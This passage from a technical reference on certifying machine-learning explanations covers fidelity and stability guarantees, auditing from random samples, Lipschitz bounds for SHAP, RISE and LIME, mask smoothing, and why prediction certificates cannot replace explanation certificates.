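Dhurandhar and colleagues also describe a special case in which sampling can give a certain result. Suppose fidelity measures only how closely the explanation's weights match the direction of the model's weights on the current piece. A model with p pieces can then produce at most p different fidelities. Once the search has found p different values, all above the threshold, it has visited every piece and can certify the entire input space. This requires knowing p and working out the model's weights at each queried input. This measure of fidelity also ignores the size of the weights, so an explanation whose weights are all ten times too large would get a perfect score.

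### Auditors who cannot choose their queries

Ecertify tries to certify one region and can place all its queries inside it. The auditor studied by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg gets only a random sample from the population, with the model's decision and a local explanation for each person. The auditor uses this sample to estimate how often the explanations are poor.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure this in two steps, for models that make yes-or-no decisions. An explanation's local loss is the probability that it disagrees with the model for a random person from its region. The user chooses an acceptable level γ, and the overall loss is the fraction of people whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. They prefer this to averaging the local losses because a few terrible explanations can have the same average as many mediocre ones.

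To estimate the local loss, the auditor needs to see several people inside the same region. The required sample therefore grows as locality, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains, shrinks. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that auditing is feasible when the regions are reasonably large, but they add that regions in high-dimensional applications are often exponentially small.

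As a rough calculation for a table like HELOC, suppose 23 features each run from 0 to 1, applicants are spread evenly, and each region is a cube of half-width 0.1. Each region then contains about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the population. Among 7,000 applicants, the expected number of times one falls inside another's region is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Real applicants are more clustered than this, but the HELOC coverage results also suggest that regions rarely contain other applicants.

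Being able to choose queries removes this particular obstacle. Ten thousand queries inside a region bound the violating share of its volume at about 0.05%, however few real people the region contains. But Ecertify's uniform test measures volume, whereas the auditor's loss is based on the number of people.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations cannot audit a high-dimensional model. They also consider a low loss necessary but not sufficient for trust, because a provider could supply explanations that match the model in every region and still mislead people in other ways.

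## Whether nearby inputs receive similar explanations

A fidelity certificate covers one explanation, computed at x and applied to the inputs around it. If an applicant whose input is close to x receives a separate explanation, the certificate does not guarantee that it will resemble the first. Stability is the separate property that nearby inputs receive similar explanations.

The lender's model can have the first property without the second. Take two applicants whose account age is 0.4 and whose credit scores are 0.699 and 0.701. The explanation computed for x, with weights (0.8, 0.5), is off by about 0.03 for both, which is within the tolerance of 0.1. But suppose each applicant receives the model's gradient at their own input. The model's slope in the credit score drops from 0.5 to 0.1 at a score of 0.7, so the first applicant gets the weights (0.5, 0.5) and the second gets (0.1, 0.5).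 The first applicant is told that the two features count equally, while the second is told that account age counts five times as much as credit score.

An explainer can easily be stable without being faithful to the model. One that assigns the same weights to every input is perfectly stable, whether or not those weights describe the model.

### How far two accurate explanations can disagree

Fidelity does force some agreement if the region is large enough. (The calculation is this reference's own.) Suppose two linear explanations, with weights α and α′, both stay within θ̄ of the model throughout a cube of half-width w. Their outputs then differ by at most 2θ̄ anywhere in the cube. The difference between them is itself linear, and at some corner it is at least w times the sum of the absolute differences in weights, so

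‖α − α′‖₁ ≤ 2θ̄ / w.

With a tolerance of 0.01 and a half-width of 0.2, the weights can differ by at most 0.1 in total.

The query-free cube is too small for this to help. Its half-width is at most θ̄/(l√d + ‖α‖₁), so the limit is at least 2‖α‖₁, which would allow every weight to reverse its sign. For the lender, the limit is about 6.8, while the absolute weights sum to only 1.3.

### Gradients that jump

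The function g(y) = |y − 0.5| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its gradient is −1 to the left of 0.5 and +1 to the right. The inputs 0.499 and 0.501 are 0.002 apart, and their gradient explanations differ by 2, which is 1,000 times the distance between the inputs. This ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach 0.5 from opposite sides.

An explanation method can also have a Lipschitz constant, λ, which limits how fast its explanations change as the input changes. The gradient of |y − 0.5| has no such constant. For gradient explanations, λ is the curvature bound M used earlier for fidelity, so certifying their stability requires M.

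Knowing l does not help to find M, even for a smooth model. For example, the model y + a sin(y/a) has slope 1 + cos(y/a), which stays between 0 and 2 for any a, so l is 2. But its curvature reaches 1/a, which grows without limit as a shrinks. With a = 0.01, the gradient falls from 2 to 0 over a distance of 0.031, even though a straight line of slope 1 stays within 0.01 of the model everywhere.

A finite M certifies both properties. Anywhere in the tangent's certified ball, which has radius √(2θ̄/M), a recomputed gradient differs from the one at x by at most √(2θ̄M). With θ̄ = 0.25 and M = 1, the radius and this limit are both 0.71. With M = 100, the radius is still positive, at 0.071, but the limit rises to 7.1, which does not restrict a model whose slope never exceeds 2.

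### Methods that average outputs

SHAP compares outputs instead of slopes, so its values don't jump at a kink. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the SHAP value for g(y) = |y − 0.5| is g(y) − g(0), which is −0.499 at both y = 0.499 and y = 0.501.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, extend this to many features. A SHAP value averages differences, each of them the output with the feature present minus the output with it removed. Moving from x to x′ changes each of those two outputs by at most L times the distance, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant, because setting the same features to zero in both inputs cannot push them further apart. The averaging weights add up to 1, so each SHAP value changes by at most 2L times the distance. Combining d such changes gives

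λ = 2d^(1/p) L,

where p identifies the distance. For Euclidean distance p is 2 and the factor is 2√d, or 9.6 for the 23 features of HELOC and 776 for an ImageNet photograph. For largest-coordinate distance the factor is 2 whatever the number of features, but L is then the constant l_∞, which may itself grow with d.

The same λ applies to methods that remove one feature at a time and record the change in output. RISE scores a feature by the average output over random masks that keep it. Each mask contributes one output rather than a difference between two, so the constant for RISE is d^(1/p) L.

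These bounds can rank the methods wrongly. An example is the earlier model that sums d features, whose Euclidean constant is √d. (The figures are this reference's own.) Its SHAP values are the features themselves, so they change at a rate of exactly 1, while the theorem's bound is 2d. If RISE keeps each feature with probability one half, its scores can change at a rate of (d + 1)/2, and its bound is d. With 23 features, RISE has half the bound of SHAP, but its scores can change 12 times as fast. All of RISE's scores change whenever the model's overall output changes, whereas SHAP's subtraction cancels most of that change. Khan and colleagues likewise found RISE less stable than SHAP, and less stable than CXPlain, a one-feature-at-a-time method.

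### When the model is only usually smooth

Khan and colleagues state their main results for models without a guaranteed Lipschitz constant. They call a model probabilistically Lipschitz if, with probability at least 1 − α, its outputs on two random inputs within distance r differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. An explainer's astuteness is the probability that its explanations for two such inputs differ by at most λ times that distance. They prove that astuteness is at least 1 − α for methods that remove one feature at a time. For SHAP it is at least 1 − β, where β is at least α and approaches α when inputs with removed features are very rare in the data. Their result for RISE covers only models that satisfy the Lipschitz inequality with certainty.

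The condition for SHAP looks too weak, because SHAP queries the model at those rare inputs. (This objection is this reference's own.) Suppose a lender's model returns 0.5 whenever the account age is above zero, as it is for every real applicant. At an age of zero, it returns 0 for credit scores below 0.5 and 1 for higher ones. The output is the same for all real applicants, so α is zero for any L. Yet the SHAP value of the credit score jumps by 0.5 at a score of 0.5, because half of it comes from outputs with the age removed (set to zero). The same model is a counterexample to the result for removing one feature at a time. A Lipschitz bound proved from the weights avoids the problem, because it also holds at inputs that no applicant has.

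Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit and no limit on its Lipschitz constant. Under the strong limit, astuteness reached 1 at smaller values of λ for all three explainers. They also compared measured astuteness with the predicted minimum for four kinds of classifier on seven datasets. The measured value was higher on average in all 84 combinations of dataset, classifier and explainer, by between 0.003 and 0.761. This supports the theorem in practice, but the test was not very local. They set r to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as close.

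On HELOC, whether SHAP or LIME was more stable depended on the model. Averaged over values of λ from 0.1 to 1.1, SHAP's astuteness was 0.13 and LIME's was 0.51 for a neural network, but for logistic regression SHAP's was 0.18 and LIME's was 0.05. The measure also depends on scale, since halving every number in an explanation halves its λ without changing what a reader learns from it.

Some explainers can give nearby inputs very different explanations, no matter how smooth the model is. LIME for tabular data can sort each feature into bins before fitting. Khan and colleagues point out that two applicants in the same bins then receive identical explanations, while two on either side of a bin's edge may receive completely different ones.

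### A bound that multiplies two constants

A simpler-looking theorem comes from Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*. They measure drift, the average change in an explanation under small random changes to the input, and convert it to a score of 1/(1 + drift). If the model has Lipschitz constant L_f near x, a step of size at most ε changes its output by at most L_f ε. If the explainer changes by at most L_E per unit of output, the drift is at most

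L_E L_f ε.

The second step assumes that the explanation depends only on the model's output, so two applicants with the same score would have to receive the same explanation. Real explainers do not work this way. For example, the function |y − 0.5| returns 0.1 at both y = 0.4 and y = 0.6, but its gradient is −1 at 0.4 and +1 at 0.6. No value of L_E makes the theorem apply to that gradient.

Sengupta and colleagues prove that the bound is tight by giving a case that attains it exactly. The case has one feature, the model f(x) = Lx and the explanation L_E f(x), so a step of δ changes the explanation by L_E L|δ|. This explanation is the prediction multiplied by a constant. The gradient of a linear model never changes, as they note, so its drift is zero. The proof shows that no constant smaller than L_E L works for every explainer that meets the assumption, but it doesn't show how close the bound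 is to the actual change for SHAP or LIME.

They also prove that stability is impossible where the model's output jumps, provided the explanation changes by at least a fixed fraction of any change in output. Gradients do not meet that condition, since a linear model's output changes while its gradient stays fixed. SHAP values meet it because they add up to the difference between the output and its average. When a boosted tree's score drops by 0.18 between two neighbouring applicants, the absolute changes in their SHAP values must add up to at least 0.18, so unstable SHAP values are correct for such a model.

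A high score is therefore not evidence that an explanation is useful, as Sengupta and colleagues say. In one test on sequences, a constant explanation scored a perfect 1, but the features it selected had no predictive value. Multiplying each gradient by its input scored 0.21 but selected features that accounted for 87% of the variance.

### Smoothing over masks

Smoothing can also certify an explanation that is a set of features, such as the patches of a photograph that LIME or SHAP ranks highest. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) calls such an explanation stable if revealing further features to the model does not change the predicted class. This property differs from both the fidelity of a linear function and agreement between neighbours, because the photograph stays the same and only the mask that hides patches changes.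 In one of the paper's examples, a model recognised a goldfish from the quarter of the image's patches with the highest SHAP values, but adding a single patch changed the prediction to "axolotl".

Their method averages the model's output over random masks that keep each feature with probability q. Revealing one more feature makes a difference only when the random mask keeps it, so it changes any class probability by at most q. The leading class can lose q and the runner-up can gain q, which gives a certified radius of

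(gap between the top two class probabilities) / (2q)

added features. Ordinary smoothing adds noise instead of dropping features, and noise in the mask could partly reveal features that the mask is supposed to hide.

The gap cannot exceed 1, so the radius is never more than 1/(2q). Keeping a quarter of the features (q = 0.25) therefore certifies at most two additions. To certify ten, q must be 0.05 or less, and a model that divides its image into 64 patches would then see about three at a time. Xue and colleagues report a small loss of accuracy. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that two of them co-wrote, describes the trade-off as severe and the certified radii as often conservative. The certificate also covers only the smoothed model, and it uses a global Lipschitz constant to bound the model's behaviour near one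 mask.

Even an exact check may find a small radius. Jin and colleagues show a LIME explanation of an image model's prediction where adding any two features leaves the prediction unchanged, but adding three can change it. A radius of 2 doesn't measure how often adding three features changes the prediction. They therefore replace the yes-or-no guarantee with a stability rate, the probability that the prediction stays the same when a random selection of up to r features is added to the explanation.

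Estimating this rate requires only queries to the original model. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples put the estimate within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence, 1,060 samples are enough, regardless of the number of features. If 459 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, then with 99% confidence at most 1% of possible additions would change it.

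Like Ecertify's uniform sampling, this limits the share of bad cases but does not rule them out. Suppose an explanation selects 16 of 64 patches. There are 18,473 ways to add up to three of the other 48, and if exactly one of these combinations changes the prediction, 459 random samples miss it about 97.5% of the time. The certifier could test all 18,473, but adding up to ten patches gives about 8.7 billion combinations, so sampling is more practical.

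Jin and colleagues prove that mild smoothing can still help. Smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and their lower bound on the stability rate by q, so even a small amount raises the bound. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the stability rate itself rises, though they observed that smoothed models tended to be more stable.

### Certifying predictions and explanations together

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that a deployed system needs separate certificates for its predictions and its explanations. Their main theorem compares two models that differ only in the weight on one feature, which is zero in all the data used for certification. The models return identical outputs on that data, so accuracy, calibration and every other statistic computed from inputs, labels and outputs are the same for both. Their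 gradients differ, and their decisions also differ once the feature becomes active in deployment. A hidden trigger planted by an attacker would behave like this. In a second version, the feature is nearly inactive instead of exactly zero, and the statistics differ only slightly.

The theorem assumes that the certifier sees outputs only on data like the certification set. A certifier who can choose queries could expose this particular difference immediately by setting the unused feature to 1. But a trigger that needs a rare combination of values would be as hard to find as the dip hidden between grid points. A Lipschitz bound proved for the whole input space also helps, because it limits the size of the unused feature's weight.

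Shakhovska and colleagues combine the two certificates in a "competence envelope", the set of operating conditions, such as shifted or scarce data, under which prediction reliability and explanation fidelity both stay above chosen thresholds. Their "fidelity" measures how closely the model's overall pattern of sensitivities matches a reference pattern, so it is closer to stability than to the accuracy of an explanation around one input.

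They prove that an envelope exists around normal conditions if the prediction guarantee is valid there and both measures vary continuously. In their experiments, the prediction certificate failed first when the data shifted, and the explanation certificate failed first when data was scarce or the model was compressed. On a dataset of climate discourse, a monitor that needs no labels predicted errors up to six years ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Using the monitor to decide when the system should abstain cut errors by 28%.

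How sharp the envelope's boundary is and whether it shrinks under stress in the same way across fields remain empirical questions. Measuring sensitivities requires access to the model's internals, which users of a closed commercial model lack. The proposed alternatives for those cases are audits on the vendor's side, weights held in escrow, or secure hardware that proves which model is running.
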